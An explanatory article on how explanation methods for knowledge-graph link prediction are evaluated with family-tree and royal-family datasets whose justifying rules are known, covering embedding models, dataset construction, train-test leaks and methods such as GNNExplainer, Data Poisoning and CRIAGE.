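# Testing explanation methods on family trees and other relations with known rules

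## Family relations as a test of explanations

An explanation method takes a trained model and one of its predictions and returns the facts that supposedly account for that prediction. People want such methods because many models give answers without readable reasons, but this also makes the methods hard to check. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) point out in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that anyone who understood the model well enough to grade an explanation would not need one.

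Researchers can partly avoid the problem by testing on facts whose reasons are fixed in advance. A grandparent is by definition a parent of a parent, so two parent links justify every grandparent link, and a researcher can compare the method's explanation with those two links. Family relations are convenient for this because nearly everyone already knows the definitions.

### The Mozart family as a set of triples

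The facts in these tests come from a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between entities such as people or places. Each fact is a triple, written (subject, relation, object). *Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions* (Lonardi, Badreddine and colleagues, 2025) gives (France, located in, Europe) and (Insulin, treats, Diabetes) as examples. The order matters because (Maria, parent, Leopold) means that Leopold is Maria's parent, and swapping the names would make Maria the parent.

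Kumar-Singh, Polleti and colleagues (2024), in *LinkLogic*, illustrate their own test with the Mozarts. Anna and Leopold are married, and Maria and Wolfgang are their children. Written out in full, the family comes to twelve triples:

- (Maria, parent, Leopold), (Maria, parent, Anna), (Wolfgang, parent, Leopold), (Wolfgang, parent, Anna)
- (Leopold, child, Maria), (Anna, child, Maria), (Leopold, child, Wolfgang), (Anna, child, Wolfgang)
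- (Anna, spouse, Leopold), (Leopold, spouse, Anna)
- (Maria, sibling, Wolfgang), (Wolfgang, sibling, Maria)

After the first triple is removed, the remaining triples still give several reasons why (Maria, parent, Leopold) should hold. The simplest is (Leopold, child, Maria), which is the same fact in the other direction. Another is that Maria has parent Anna, and Anna has spouse Leopold. A third is that Maria has sibling Wolfgang, and Wolfgang has parent Leopold. The last two are paths, which are chains of triples in which each triple begins at the entity where the previous one ended.

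The path through Anna is weaker than the one through Wolfgang because Anna's husband could be Maria's stepfather. The path through Wolfgang cannot fail in this dataset, because Kumar-Singh and colleagues count two people as siblings only if each has exactly two parents in the graph and they share both. This definition excludes half-siblings, who would invalidate the inference.

### How a model scores a missing link

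Real knowledge graphs have many gaps like the one just made by hand. Link prediction is the task of estimating whether a triple missing from the graph is true. Researchers usually treat it as a ranking problem. They pose the query (Maria, parent, ?), have the model score every entity as a possible answer, and check how high Leopold ranks.

Most of the models in question are embedding models, which give each entity and each relation a learned vector (a list of numbers) and compute a triple's score from those vectors. One of the simplest is DistMult, which Yang, Yih and colleagues (2014) tested in *Embedding Entities and Relations for Learning and Inference in Knowledge Bases*. Its score multiplies the three vectors position by position and adds up the products:

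$$f(s, r, o) = \sum_i s_i \, r_i \, o_i$$

In this invented example, each vector has two numbers, whereas real ones have a hundred or more. Maria is (1, 2), the relation parent is (2, 0.5), Leopold is (1, 1) and the city of Augsburg is (−1, 1). The score of (Maria, parent, Leopold) is 1×2×1 + 2×0.5×1 = 3, and the score of (Maria, parent, Augsburg) is 1×2×(−1) + 2×0.5×1 = −1, so Leopold correctly ranks above Augsburg. Many implementations pass the score through the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−x), and treat the result as a probability, which is about 0.95 for Leopold and 0.27 for Augsburg.

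Training starts with random vectors and goes through the true triples in the graph in batches. For each true triple, it makes false ones by swapping in a different subject or object, then adjusts the vectors so that the true triple scores higher than the false ones. Yang and colleagues found that, on a subset of the public database Freebase, DistMult ranked the right entity in the top ten 57.7% of the time, compared with 41.4% for the most complex model they tried.

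Because multiplication ignores order, DistMult also gives (Leopold, parent, Maria) a score of 3, a defect that matters a good deal for families. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the model has trouble encoding the difference between a relation and its inverse, and *Knowledge Base Completion* (2017) calls the assumption that all relations are symmetric "clearly unrealistic". If a woman has both parents and children in the graph, training raises the score of (her child, parent, her) and also that of the reversed triple, which would make the child her parent. A query for her parents will therefore return her children too. Kumar-Singh and colleagues avoided this by choosing ComplEx, a related model whose vectors contain complex numbers, so its scores can depend on direction.

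In DistMult on its own, Wolfgang's parent link can affect Maria's score only through training, by having nudged the vectors at some earlier point. A relational graph convolutional network (RGCN) brings the neighbours into the calculation directly. Schlichtkrull, van den Berg and colleagues (2017), who introduced it in *Modeling Relational Data with Graph Convolutional Networks*, compute an entity's vector from the vectors of the entities it links to, with separate weights for each relation. One layer of the network does this:

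$$h_i' = \sigma\Big( \sum_{r} \sum_{j \in N_i^r} \frac{1}{c_{i,r}} W_r h_j + W_0 h_i \Big)$$

Here h_i is the current vector of entity i, and h_i′ is its new one. N_i^r is the set of i's neighbours under relation r, W_r is a matrix of learned weights for that relation, and c_{i,r} is a normalising constant, often the number of those neighbours. W_0 is the matrix applied to the entity's own current vector, and σ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each direction of a relation has its own matrix.

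When Maria's link to Leopold is missing, the layer updates her vector by multiplying Anna's vector by the parent matrix and Wolfgang's by the sibling matrix, doing the same for the links that point at her, and adding the results to a transformed copy of her own vector. The same layer also adds information from Leopold's vector to Wolfgang's, so a second layer can pass some of it to Maria along the two links of the sibling path. The architecture allows this, but the trained weights may not carry anything useful along that path.

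The RGCN produces only vectors, so a scoring function has to turn them into a prediction. Schlichtkrull and colleagues used DistMult for this and reported a 29.8% improvement over DistMult alone on a harder Freebase subset. The combination is also symmetric, because DistMult gives the same score in both directions for any vectors. *Evaluating Explanations of Relational Graph Convolutional Network Link Predictions on Knowledge Graphs* (Halliwell, 2022) tests explanations of this combination on family data, where most relations have a direction.

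### What an explanation of a predicted link claims

Suppose a model gives (Maria, parent, Leopold) a high score, and an explanation method returns (Maria, sibling, Wolfgang) and (Wolfgang, parent, Leopold). Both triples are true, and together they imply the prediction, but the explanation is correct only if they are more responsible for the model's score than other triples in the graph. Lonardi and colleagues ask which training triples most affect a prediction's score, and by how much.

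An explanation can be necessary or sufficient. A necessary explanation is a small set of triples whose removal from the training data, followed by retraining, makes the prediction's rank fall as far as possible. A sufficient explanation is a small set that would preserve the rank if the model were trained on that set alone. Both are hard to check directly. Retraining for every candidate set takes a lot of compute, so most methods estimate the effect instead, and an embedding model trained on only two or three triples would hardly learn meaningful vectors.

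Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish between the faithfulness and the plausibility of an explanation. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the model relied on. It is plausible to the degree that it convinces people or, in tests with known rules, agrees with the rules. They worry about confusing the two, and give the example of a judge who reads an explanation of a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend. If the explanation is convincing but does not describe the model, the judge is arguably worse off than with no explanation.

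An example from Kumar-Singh and colleagues shows how the two standards can disagree. One version of their data had parent, child and spouse relations but no sibling relation. Their method's explanation for the model's prediction that Anne Frank's parent was Edith Frank included (Anne Frank, spouse, Margot Frank). Margot was Anne's sister, so this is absurd as a reason and would fail any comparison with the rules of kinship.

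The explanation may still be a fair description of the model. Kumar-Singh and colleagues suggest that the model had no vector for siblings and used the spouse vector instead, since both relations hold in either direction. Replacing the odd triple with (Anne Frank, sibling, Margot Frank) would make the explanation plausible but unfaithful, because this model had no sibling relation to rely on.

The claim that the example's explanation is faithful to the model is a hypothesis with some support. The same thing happened for ten predictions in all, and when the researchers added sibling links and retrained the model, it assigned six of the ten pairs to the sibling relation. But the simplified model behind these explanations matched the real one only loosely. For true facts across all thirteen relations, it accounted on average for 29% of the variation in the real model's scores, and for more in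 family relations.

### Why families suit the test

Halliwell's simplest reason for choosing family relations is that they require no prior domain knowledge. Almost anyone can say what makes someone a grandparent, but deciding which facts justify (Insulin, treats, Diabetes) takes a specialist, and two specialists might disagree.

Kinship also provides several kinds of rule in a small domain. A rule here is an if-then statement about relations, and the triples that satisfy its "if" part for a given fact are that fact's known explanation, called the ground-truth explanation in the literature. Adding Leopold's father, Johann Georg, gives the example a grandparent.

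| Kind of relation | Rule | Fact | Known explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | If X has spouse Y, then Y has spouse X | (Leopold, spouse, Anna) | (Anna, spouse, Leopold) |
| Inverse | If Y has child X, then X has parent Y | (Maria, parent, Leopold) | (Leopold, child, Maria) |
| Chained | If X has parent P and P has parent Y, then X has grandparent Y | (Maria, grandparent, Johann Georg) | (Maria, parent, Leopold), (Leopold, parent, Johann Georg) |

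Symmetric and inverse rules need only one triple, so they test whether a method can find a single link. Chained rules test more than that, because in the grandparent example one of the two triples does not mention Johann Georg and the other does not mention Maria. Researchers can also combine rules to make the reasoning longer without requiring the reader to learn anything new. Inferring a great-grandparent takes three parent links, and an inverse rule can supply any link that the graph stores in the opposite direction.

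Embedding models can capture at least some chains of relations. Yang and colleagues found that the product of two relations' learned matrices tends to approximate the matrix of the relation they compose. They used this to recover rules, such as one that infers a person's nationality from the country their birthplace is in. Testing whether an explanation method can recover a chained rule makes sense only if some model can learn one.

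Simple rules also create a risk that test answers leak into the training data. A graph that stores both parent and child links contains each fact twice, and if one copy is in the training data and the other in the test data, the model can answer by looking up the reverse. Schlichtkrull and colleagues describe how two standard datasets were found to have this flaw on such a large scale that a simple linear classifier beat the existing systems. In such a case, an explanation that returns the reversed triple may be entirely correct, but the researcher learns very little from it about whether the method can find a chain.

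Not every familiar inference about families is a strict rule, so Kumar-Singh and colleagues give the path through a sibling a confidence of 1 in their test and the path through a parent's spouse only 0.5. The known explanation depends on written definitions, even for words that everyone thinks they understand.

### Hinton's two family trees

Researchers used family trees to study the inner workings of neural networks long before they had explanation methods to test. *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) used two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each. It covered twelve relations: father, mother, husband, wife, son, daughter, uncle, aunt, brother, sister, nephew and niece. Together, the trees gave 104 facts. Each fact consists of a person, a relation and all the correct answers, so Colin's two aunts count as one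 fact, and the number of triples is slightly higher.

The network received a person and a relation and had to activate the output units for the right people. Each person had a separate input unit, so the input carried no information about which people were similar. The signal for the person then passed through a layer of only six units. With 24 people, the network could not give each person their own unit in that layer, so it had to represent people by features they shared.

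Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 facts and tested it on the other four. He did this twice from different random starting weights, and the network got all four right in one run and three in the other. Eight test answers are weak evidence of generalisation, and he seems to have cared more about what the six units had learned to represent.

He found out by examining the weights between the input and those units. One unit mainly separated the English from the Italians. Another encoded generation, with an intermediate level of activity for the middle one, and a third encoded which branch of the family a person belonged to. The input did not label anyone's generation or branch. Most of the units ignored nationality, so an English person and the Italian in the same position had very similar representations, and in the test cases the network tended slightly to activate the counterpart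 in the other tree as well.

None of the six units encoded sex, which surprised Hinton at first. He explained that the relation already determines the sex of the answer, since an aunt is always a woman. The sex of the person in the question was therefore redundant, and one of the units that represented the relation predicted the sex of the answer instead. Someone listing in advance the features a network must use for kinship would probably have put sex near the top, which would have been wrong for the people in the question.

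Later work on the same task mostly aimed to improve prediction. In *Learning hierarchical structures with Linear Relational Embedding*, Paccanaro and Hinton reported that their method generalised better on family relationships than any previously published method. Halliwell returned to the reasons behind family links with the Royalty datasets, where each link comes with the one set of triples that justifies it.

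## Building a graph whose explanations are known

To be sure which facts justify a link, a researcher has to write the rule that produces the link and then apply it to every fact in the graph. Halliwell, Gandon and Lecue (2021) did this for the two Royalty datasets in *A Simplified Benchmark for Non-ambiguous Explanations of Knowledge Graph Link Prediction*. They started with stored facts about royal families and wrote a few rules. A reasoner, a program that applies logical rules to a graph, then derived every fact that follows and recorded which facts each derivation used.

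### From base facts to derived facts

The rules are Horn clauses. A clause is a series of statements joined by "or", some of them negated, and a Horn clause has at most one statement without a negation. Halliwell and colleagues use the strict kind, which has exactly one. In this form the grandparent rule is

$$\neg\,\text{parent}(X,P)\;\lor\;\neg\,\text{parent}(P,Y)\;\lor\;\text{grandparent}(X,Y)$$

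where parent(X, P) is another way of writing the triple (X, parent, P), and the clause holds for every choice of X, P and Y. If both parent statements are true, the first two parts of the clause are false, so the third has to be true. The clause is therefore equivalent to an if-then rule, which logicians usually write with the conclusion first:

$$\text{grandparent}(X,Y)\leftarrow\text{parent}(X,P)\land\text{parent}(P,Y)$$

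When a clause has exactly one positive statement, every match gives the reasoner a definite fact to add. The clause "if X has parent Y, then Y is X's mother or Y is X's father" has two, so a program that found (Maria, parent, Leopold) could not use it to add a fact without information about Leopold's sex.

The reasoner works by forward chaining. It searches the graph for triples that fit the "if" part of a rule, adds the triple in the "then" part, and repeats the search until a pass adds nothing new. The process always stops because these rules only link entities that are already in the graph.

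In an example from Halliwell and colleagues, the graph contains (Princess Marie Anne, parent, Louis XIV) and (Louis XIV, parent, Anne of Austria). These triples meet both conditions of the rule, with Marie Anne as X, Louis XIV as P and Anne of Austria as Y, so the reasoner adds (Princess Marie Anne, grandparent, Anne of Austria). It stores the two parent triples with the new one as its known explanation. A person has to choose the rule, but nobody has to judge afterwards which facts were good reasons for the new triple.

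The record contains only the last step of a derivation, which matters when a derivation has several steps. Suppose a further rule derives great-grandparents from a parent link and a grandparent link. The reasoner would record those two triples. A researcher who wants explanations made of base facts would replace the grandparent triple with the two parent links it was derived from, giving three triples. The two explanations share only one triple, so a method that returned one would score badly against the other. This choice doesn't arise in the Royalty datasets because none of their rules takes a grandparent link as a condition.

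Recording triples during the derivation also avoids having to reconstruct them later. Charoensit, Carral and colleagues point out in *Rule-aware Datalog Fact Explanation Using Group-SAT Solver* that one can always determine exactly which facts and rules yield a derived fact. But the usual way is to use a general-purpose logic solver, which takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the knowledge base.

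The derived facts go back into the graph and can change its shape considerably. *Unlocking Advanced Graph Machine Learning Insights through Knowledge Completion* (2025) reports adding 598 missing relationships to a royal family tree, which increased Albert of Saxe-Coburg-Gotha's links from 9 to 112. A model trained on the completed tree would learn his vector from a very different set of links.

### The Royalty datasets and their counts

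Royalty-20k covers marriage and succession to the throne, and Royalty-30k covers marriage and descent. Both datasets use the symmetric rule for spouses. In Royalty-20k, X has successor Y if Y has predecessor X, and a matching rule derives predecessors from successors. Royalty-30k adds the grandparent rule. Halliwell and colleagues give these counts:

| Dataset | Relation | Triples | Derived by a rule | Size of each known explanation |
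|---|---|---|---|---|
| Royalty-20k | spouse | 7,526 | 3,763 | 1 |
| Royalty-20k | successor | 6,277 | 2,003 | 1 |
| Royalty-20k | predecessor | 6,277 | 2,159 | 1 |
| Royalty-20k | all | 20,080 | 7,924 | |
| Royalty-30k | spouse | 7,526 | 3,763 | 1 |
| Royalty-30k | grandparent | 7,736 | 7,736 | 2 |
| Royalty-30k | parent | 15,472 | 0 | none |
| Royalty-30k | all | 30,734 | 11,499 | |

The rows add up to the totals, except that the derived triples in Royalty-20k add up to 7,925, one more than the published figure. Exactly half of the spouse triples are derived, which would be expected if the base data recorded each marriage in only one direction.

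The succession rows suggest how incomplete the base data was. If the counts include only the triples the reasoner added, 2,003 successions originally had just a predecessor link and 2,159 had just a successor link. The base data would then have recorded the other 2,115 of the 6,277 successions, about a third, in both directions.

The parent row has 15,472 triples, exactly twice the 7,736 grandparent triples, and each grandparent triple has two parent triples in its explanation. Real families would not normally produce this ratio, because relatives share parent links. For example, Maria and Wolfgang both have parent Leopold, and Leopold has parent Johann Georg. The two grandparent triples share (Leopold, parent, Johann Georg) in their explanations, so there are only three parent triples, or four if the shared one is counted twice.

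Halliwell and colleagues do not say how they counted, but they probably counted a parent triple once for every explanation it appears in. The alternative is that no two explanations share a parent triple, which is very hard to believe because the grandparent triples involve 4,330 people. Without sharing, each parent could link a child to only one grandparent. A child would then have at most two grandparents, so 7,736 grandparent triples would need at least 3,868 grandchildren. None of these grandchildren could also be a grandparent, because the triple linking them to their own child would then appear in two explanations. That would leave at most 462 grandparents, with an average of almost 17 grandchildren each, every one through a different child.

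A coincidence is still possible, since the graph could hold parent links that no explanation uses. But if the count does include repeats, Royalty-30k has fewer than 30,734 different facts. Repeats in the data files themselves would be worse, because the model would train more on some parent links than on others, and a random split could put copies of the same link in both the training and test data.

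### Keeping to one explanation per fact

Halliwell and colleagues wanted every fact to have exactly one known explanation, so that a method would never have to choose arbitrarily between two right answers. In their example, the matching predecessor link justifies a successor link, but parenthood may correlate with succession, so someone could reasonably count a parent link as a reason too. They therefore put succession in one dataset and parenthood in another. Neither includes child links, which would give every parent triple a reverse and therefore an explanation. Halliwell describes having one explanation per fact as a simplified case, since in practice links often have more than one, and his later French Royalty dataset allows for several.

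Halliwell and colleagues claim that every triple in the training and test data has one explanation, but the parent triples, half of Royalty-30k by their count, have none. The abstract of *Linked Data Ground Truth for Quantitative and Qualitative Evaluation of Explanations*, which presents the same datasets, claims an explanation only for each "predictable triple". The grandparent rule also doesn't guarantee a unique explanation by itself. If someone's parents are both children of the same person, as when half-siblings marry, two different pairs of parent links justify the same grandparent link.

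A more serious limit is that the explanation is unique only under the dataset's rules. Royalty-30k also has spouse links, so it could contain (Princess Marie Anne, grandparent, Louis XIII) and (Louis XIII, spouse, Anne of Austria). Anyone who knew these two facts would guess that Anne was Marie Anne's grandmother, and a model could learn to make the same guess. The dataset has no rule for this inference, so the known explanation includes neither triple.

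### Real families and generated ones

Halliwell and colleagues used real royal families, and Kumar-Singh and colleagues took theirs from Freebase. Real data has familiar names and the irregularities of actual families, such as remarriages, childless couples and ancestors with hundreds of descendants. It also has gaps. For example, the graph of people that *WikiDataSets* (2019) extracted from the public database Wikidata has 212,661 father links but only 44,035 mother links.

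Gaps like these limit what a reasoner can derive. Without a link to someone's mother, it cannot find the grandparents on her side, so some true grandparent links never enter the graph and have no known explanation. Gaps can also harm training. A swap meant to make a false triple can produce a true grandmother link that is missing from the graph, and the model then learns to score it low.

The same Wikidata graph also probably stores most parent facts twice, once as a child link and once as a father or mother link. It has 255,885 child links and 256,696 father and mother links combined.

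Generating the families gives the researcher control over all of this. The program that generates a family has the complete tree, so the researcher can delete a fifth of the mother links, or add some false ones, and still know the true relationship between any two people. The number of generations sets the longest possible chain. Barile, d'Amato and Fanizzi (2025) note in *GRainsaCK* that FTREE, a synthetic family-tree dataset, has no fixed size for this reason. The drawback is that any pattern in how the program builds families also appears in the data. If it gives every couple two children, a model can learn to expect exactly one sibling, which would be useless for real families.

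*PyGraft* (Hubert, Monnin and colleagues, 2023) presents a general-purpose generator that first creates a schema, which lists the relations and their logical properties, and then a graph that conforms to it. The user chooses the number of entities and triples, and what share of the relations should be symmetric, transitive or the inverse of another relation. A reasoner then checks the result for contradictions.

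Checking a graph for contradictions does not record how its facts are derived, so a researcher would still have to run a rule-tracing reasoner over the graph to get the explanations. PyGraft also has no setting for rules that chain two links of one relation into a link of another, as the grandparent rule does. The closest setting is transitivity, as in the rule that an ancestor of an ancestor is an ancestor.

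*IntelliGraphs* (Thanapalasingam, van Krieken and colleagues, 2026) provides five datasets of small graphs that obey written rules, two from Wikidata and three synthetic. In one of the synthetic datasets, each graph is a route through four different Dutch cities, with one leg each by train, car and bicycle. The generator adds one triple at a time and checks the rules at each step. With 49 cities there are about 30 million valid routes, and the dataset has 100,000, so a model gains little by memorising which cities go together.

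These datasets test whether a model can produce a whole graph that obeys the rules, but they contain no explanations of why any single link should hold. Thanapalasingam and colleagues warn that logical consistency does not guarantee factual accuracy, since a route can be valid even if no train runs between the two cities. An invented family can likewise satisfy every rule of kinship without describing real people, which is fine for testing explanations.

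### Reversed links and half-links in the test data

Even with perfect rules, the way the researcher divides the triples into training and test data can make the test much easier than it looks. Schlichtkrull and colleagues described a leak in which the training data contains the reverse of a test triple. This leak is hard to avoid in the Royalty datasets because the known explanation of a spouse link is the reversed triple, so keeping that explanation in the training data reveals the answer. Putting both directions in the test data prevents the leak but removes the known explanation from the graph that the explanation method searches.

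Each of the 20,080 triples in Royalty-20k can be explained by a single triple, its own reverse, which gives the answer away. For spouse links, the RGCN doesn't have to learn this rule, because its DistMult scores are the same in both directions. Grandparent links are a better test because the parent links that explain them can stay in the training data without directly giving away the answer.

A split can also leave weaker hints. *Half a Link can Be Enough to Predict a Whole Link* (Gregucci, Theeb and colleagues, 2026) studies hints called half-links. Suppose the test triple is (Maria, grandparent, Johann Georg). If the graph contains (Wolfgang, grandparent, Johann Georg), it already shows half of the test triple, that Johann Georg is somebody's grandparent. If the graph gives Maria another grandparent, it shows the other half. Neither is a leak in the usual sense, since the test triple itself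 is absent, but both narrow down the answer.

Gregucci and colleagues counted half-links in 57 datasets used to test models that predict links in graphs they have not trained on. On average, both halves were visible for 40.9% of test triples and neither half for 7.1%. The share with both halves visible ranged from 0% in some datasets to 98% in another because of how their builders had divided the data, not because they had decided how hard the test should be. Which halves are visible strongly affects results, which are usually measured by mean reciprocal rank (MRR). MRR averages 1 divided by the rank of the right answer, so first place counts as 1 and second place as 0.5. Over 51 of the datasets, the gap in MRR between the easiest and hardest of the four combinations of visible and hidden halves was about 0.4, as large as the overall average MRR.

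### A baseline that cannot follow a chain

*A Simple Baseline for Inductive Knowledge Base Completion* (Meilicke, Gemulla and colleagues, 2026) examines a stricter way of dividing the data, in which a model trains on one graph and predicts links in another that shares no entities with it. Researchers build such pairs by cutting two separate pieces out of one large graph. Because the model has never seen any of the people in the second graph, it is meant to succeed only by carrying over general knowledge, such as the rule for grandparents.

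As a side effect, the cut removes links to entities that many others link to. The profession "actor" can be in only one of the two pieces, so actors in the other piece lose their profession link, and the remaining professions take a larger share. In the full version of one Freebase dataset, 20.7% of profession links point to "actor", and no other profession reaches 10%. In the four inductive versions, the most common profession accounts for 35% to 66.2% of profession links. Ranking professions by popularity alone gives an MRR of 43.2% on the full data and up to 84.8% on the inductive versions.

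Popularity is one kind of shortcut, a pattern that predicts the right answer without following the intended rule. To find out how far shortcuts can go, Meilicke and colleagues used AnyBURL, a program that learns rules from data. As *SAFRAN* (2021) explains, it takes random walks through a graph, treats each path as a very specific rule, and then generalises it. The full program is strong competition for embedding models, and *Knowledge Graph Embedding for Link Prediction* (2020) reports that it outperforms most of them. Meilicke and colleagues restricted it to rules whose "if" part needs at most one triple, such as these from one of the Freebase versions:

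- A person's profession is actor (right 66.2% of the time).
- Someone who has made a film is a film director (33.3%).
- If Y is a friend of X, then X is a friend of Y (66.6%).

The restricted program scores each candidate answer by the most reliable rule that applies to it. The program can reverse a link but cannot combine two parent links into a grandparent link.

They compared it with ULTRA, a leading model pretrained on other graphs and applied to new ones without further training. Averaging the published figures over 27 splits gives an MRR of 42.9% for the restricted program and 43.5% for ULTRA. The program beat the best models from before ULTRA on 23 of the splits, and on six it scored higher than every other model, including a version of ULTRA with extra training for the task.

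Meilicke and colleagues conclude that good results on these datasets are not sufficient evidence that a model has transferred relational knowledge. They are right not to claim more, because ULTRA could be using longer chains and happen to score about the same. But if one-triple rules are enough to do well, a good score doesn't show that a model followed a chain, and an explanation method that returned a single triple might be describing the model correctly.

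They suspect that both systems exploit the skewed frequencies, and their supplementary results show that the benefit of doing so varies a lot between datasets. The popularity rule alone reaches an MRR of 50% on one split and around 20% on the four inductive Freebase versions. On the four splits of WordNet, a database of word meanings, it reaches only 0.7% to 6.3%, while the restricted program as a whole scores between 37.7% and 64.6%. Most of the program's success on WordNet must therefore come from rules that use one triple, such as reversing a link. The same shortcut could work on family graphs because they have many reversible links.

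## Explanation methods and the links they can return

Some explanation methods return a single triple for every prediction. Others return several, but most search only part of the graph. The known explanation for a grandparent link has two triples, so a method may be unable to return both, even if it correctly ranks every triple it searches.

For (Maria, grandparent, Johann Georg), the two triples are Maria's parent link, (Maria, parent, Leopold), and Leopold's parent link, (Leopold, parent, Johann Georg).

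Barile and colleagues, whose GRainsaCK library implements several of the methods below, divide an explanation method into a set of candidate explanations, a measure of how relevant each candidate is, and a search for the best one. The methods differ most in how they measure relevance. A measure that takes little compute usually works only for certain triples, so a method that uses one has to leave the others out.

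### Masks and derivatives in a graph network

*GNNExplainer* (2019) introduced a method of the same name for graph neural networks such as the RGCN. Given a trained network, its graph and one prediction, the method searches for a small part of the graph from which the network would still make that prediction, without changing the trained weights. A network with two layers can only use links within two steps of an entity, so the method searches only those links, which form the computation graph. A link prediction uses the vectors of two entities, so the search includes links within two steps of either one.

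The method maximises the mutual information between the prediction Y and the part of the graph it keeps, G_S:

$$\max_{G_S} \; MI(Y, G_S) = H(Y \mid G_c) - H(Y \mid G_S)$$

Here G_c is the full computation graph, and H is entropy, which measures how uncertain the network's output is. *A Meta-Learning Approach for Training Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2021) points out that the first term is constant for a trained network, so the task is to find the subgraph that leaves the output least uncertain.

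Trying every subgraph is impractical, since even 20 links have more than a million subsets. GNNExplainer instead gives each link a number between 0 and 1, called a mask value, and multiplies the link by it. *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* (2024) writes the quantity to minimise as

$$L(M) = \ell\big(f(G_M), y\big) + C(M)$$

where f(G_M) is the network's output on the masked graph, ℓ measures how far that output is from the original prediction y, and C(M) is a constraint on the mask, which in GNNExplainer favours few links and values close to 0 or 1. Gradient descent adjusts the mask values in small steps to lower L. The method then returns the k links with the highest values, and the user chooses k.

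In an invented example, the network's score for Maria's grandparent link is 4m₁m₂ + m₃ − 2. The mask values m₁ and m₂ belong to the two parent links, and m₃ belongs to (Maria, sibling, Wolfgang). m₁ and m₂ are multiplied because information from Johann Georg has to cross both parent links to reach Maria. With every link in place, the score is 3, which gives a probability of 0.95. Dropping the sibling link lowers the probability to 0.88, and dropping either parent link lowers it to 0.27. If k is 2, the best choice is the two parent links.

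GNNExplainer doesn't require the k links it returns to form a path. *Explain Graph Neural Networks to Understand Weighted Graph Features in Node Classification* (2020) notes that they may not form a connected piece that includes the entity in question. For example, GNNExplainer could return Leopold's parent link together with (Maria, parent, Anna), which isn't connected to it. Gradient descent may also settle on a mask that isn't the best, because real networks lack the convexity that would rule this out.

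ExplaiNE measures how the predicted probability changes when an existing link becomes slightly weaker. If P_ij is the predicted probability of a link between i and j, and a_kl is the weight of an existing link between k and l (1 when the link is present), the relevance of the existing link is the derivative

$$E(k,l) = \frac{\partial P_{ij}}{\partial a_{kl}}$$

ExplaiNE ranks the existing links by derivative. A large positive derivative means that weakening the link would quickly lower the probability. In the invented example, the derivative is 0.18 for each parent link and 0.045 for the sibling link, so the parent links rank first, in agreement with the mask.

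However, the derivative describes only a very small change. Based on the derivative, removing a parent link would lower the probability by 0.18, but the actual drop is 0.68. The estimate is wrong because the rest of the path does not stay intact and the slope does not stay constant when a link is removed completely.

Masks and derivatives can select the same links. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) analyses a simple case in which each neighbour contributes separately to the network's output. In this case, GNNExplainer's best subgraph contains exactly the links with a positive contribution, calculated as the derivative multiplied by the neighbour's input. The grandparent path does not fit this case because its two links contribute only when both are present.

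Both methods can return triples that contain neither Maria nor Johann Georg. In an RGCN, any link in the computation graph can have a mask value or a non-zero derivative, and the user can choose how many of the top links to keep.

### Estimating the effect of removing one triple

DistMult on its own uses no links at prediction time, so there is nothing to mask. Data Poisoning and CRIAGE instead estimate how a triple's presence in training affected the prediction, without retraining the model. Both started as attacks, meant to find the one triple whose removal or addition would most damage a prediction. Rossi, Firmani and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Link Prediction Systems based on Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, observe that the most damaging triple to remove is much like a necessary explanation.

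Data Poisoning shifts the subject's vector in the direction that lowers the prediction's score fastest, then checks which of the subject's other triples get worse along with it. For a predicted triple (s, r, o) and a candidate (s, r′, o′), Lonardi and colleagues describe a calculation that amounts to

$$\tilde{s} = s - \eta\,\frac{\partial f(s,r,o)}{\partial s}, \qquad D = f(s,r',o') - \lambda f(\tilde{s},r',o')$$

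where η is a small step and λ is a weight. The method returns the candidates with the largest D. The number to return is fixed in advance, and is usually one.

In DistMult, the derivative is the relation vector multiplied position by position by the object vector. In the earlier example, Maria's vector was (1, 2) and the product of parent and Leopold was (2, 0.5). Suppose the product of grandparent and Johann Georg is (1, 1), and that of sibling and Wolfgang is (1, 0.5). With a step of 0.1, Maria's vector becomes (0.9, 1.9). The score of her parent link falls from 3 to 2.75, and that of her sibling link falls from 2 to 1.85. With λ at 1, Data Poisoning returns the parent link because its score falls more.

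For DistMult with λ at 1, D is η times the dot product of the candidate's relation-object product and the prediction's. Data Poisoning therefore picks the triple that pulled Maria's vector in the direction most favourable to the prediction. Leopold's parent link does not contain Maria, so shifting her vector does not change the link's score, and this calculation cannot assess the link. Lonardi and colleagues also describe an indirect version that uses a heuristic to estimate how removing a triple one step further out would affect the prediction through the triples in between.

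CRIAGE uses influence functions, a statistical technique for estimating how a fitted model would change if one training example were missing. Rossi and colleagues report that an earlier general method of this kind became very slow on datasets with more than a few hundred entities. CRIAGE avoids this slowdown with a first-order approximation that gives a formula for the change in score, then checks every candidate.

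The same reasoning can be worked out for DistMult. Let z be the position-by-position product of the prediction's subject and relation vectors, and z′ the same product for a candidate triple with the same object. If the model is trained with the logistic loss and only the object's vector can move, removing the candidate changes the prediction's score by approximately

$$\Delta f \approx -(1 - p')\; z^{\top} H^{-1} z'$$

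where p′ is the probability the model gives the candidate, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the remaining training loss with respect to the object's vector. The loss in score is large when z and z′ are similar, after the weighting by H, and when the model was not already certain of the candidate.

Only Johann Georg's vector moves, so the candidate links must contain him. Leopold's parent link has Johann Georg as its object, but the object of Maria's parent link is Leopold. Lonardi and colleagues list only triples whose object is the predicted object, whereas Rossi and colleagues also include triples whose object is the predicted subject. Both descriptions therefore exclude Maria's parent link.

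For the same prediction, the direct version of Data Poisoning can return only Maria's parent link, and CRIAGE can return only Leopold's. Because neither method can return the other's link, someone who ran both might mistake their different results for conflicting evidence about the model.

CRIAGE's restriction also seems to weaken its results outside family data. *eXpath* (2024) reports how often removing one fact chosen by each method moved a correct answer out of first place. The rate averaged about 16% for CRIAGE and 55% for Data Poisoning across the eight combinations of model and dataset with figures for both. The paper gives no CRIAGE figures for a third model, TransE, which adds vectors where DistMult multiplies them. Rossi and colleagues consider it unclear how to adapt CRIAGE's approximation to models that do not multiply.

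### Retraining a stand-in entity

Removing one fact often doesn't change the model's prediction because the model has other evidence. Rossi and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts Barack Obama's American nationality. The most influential fact may be that he was president of the USA, but without it the model could still rely on his membership of the 109th US Congress. Their method, Kelpie, therefore tests sets of facts.

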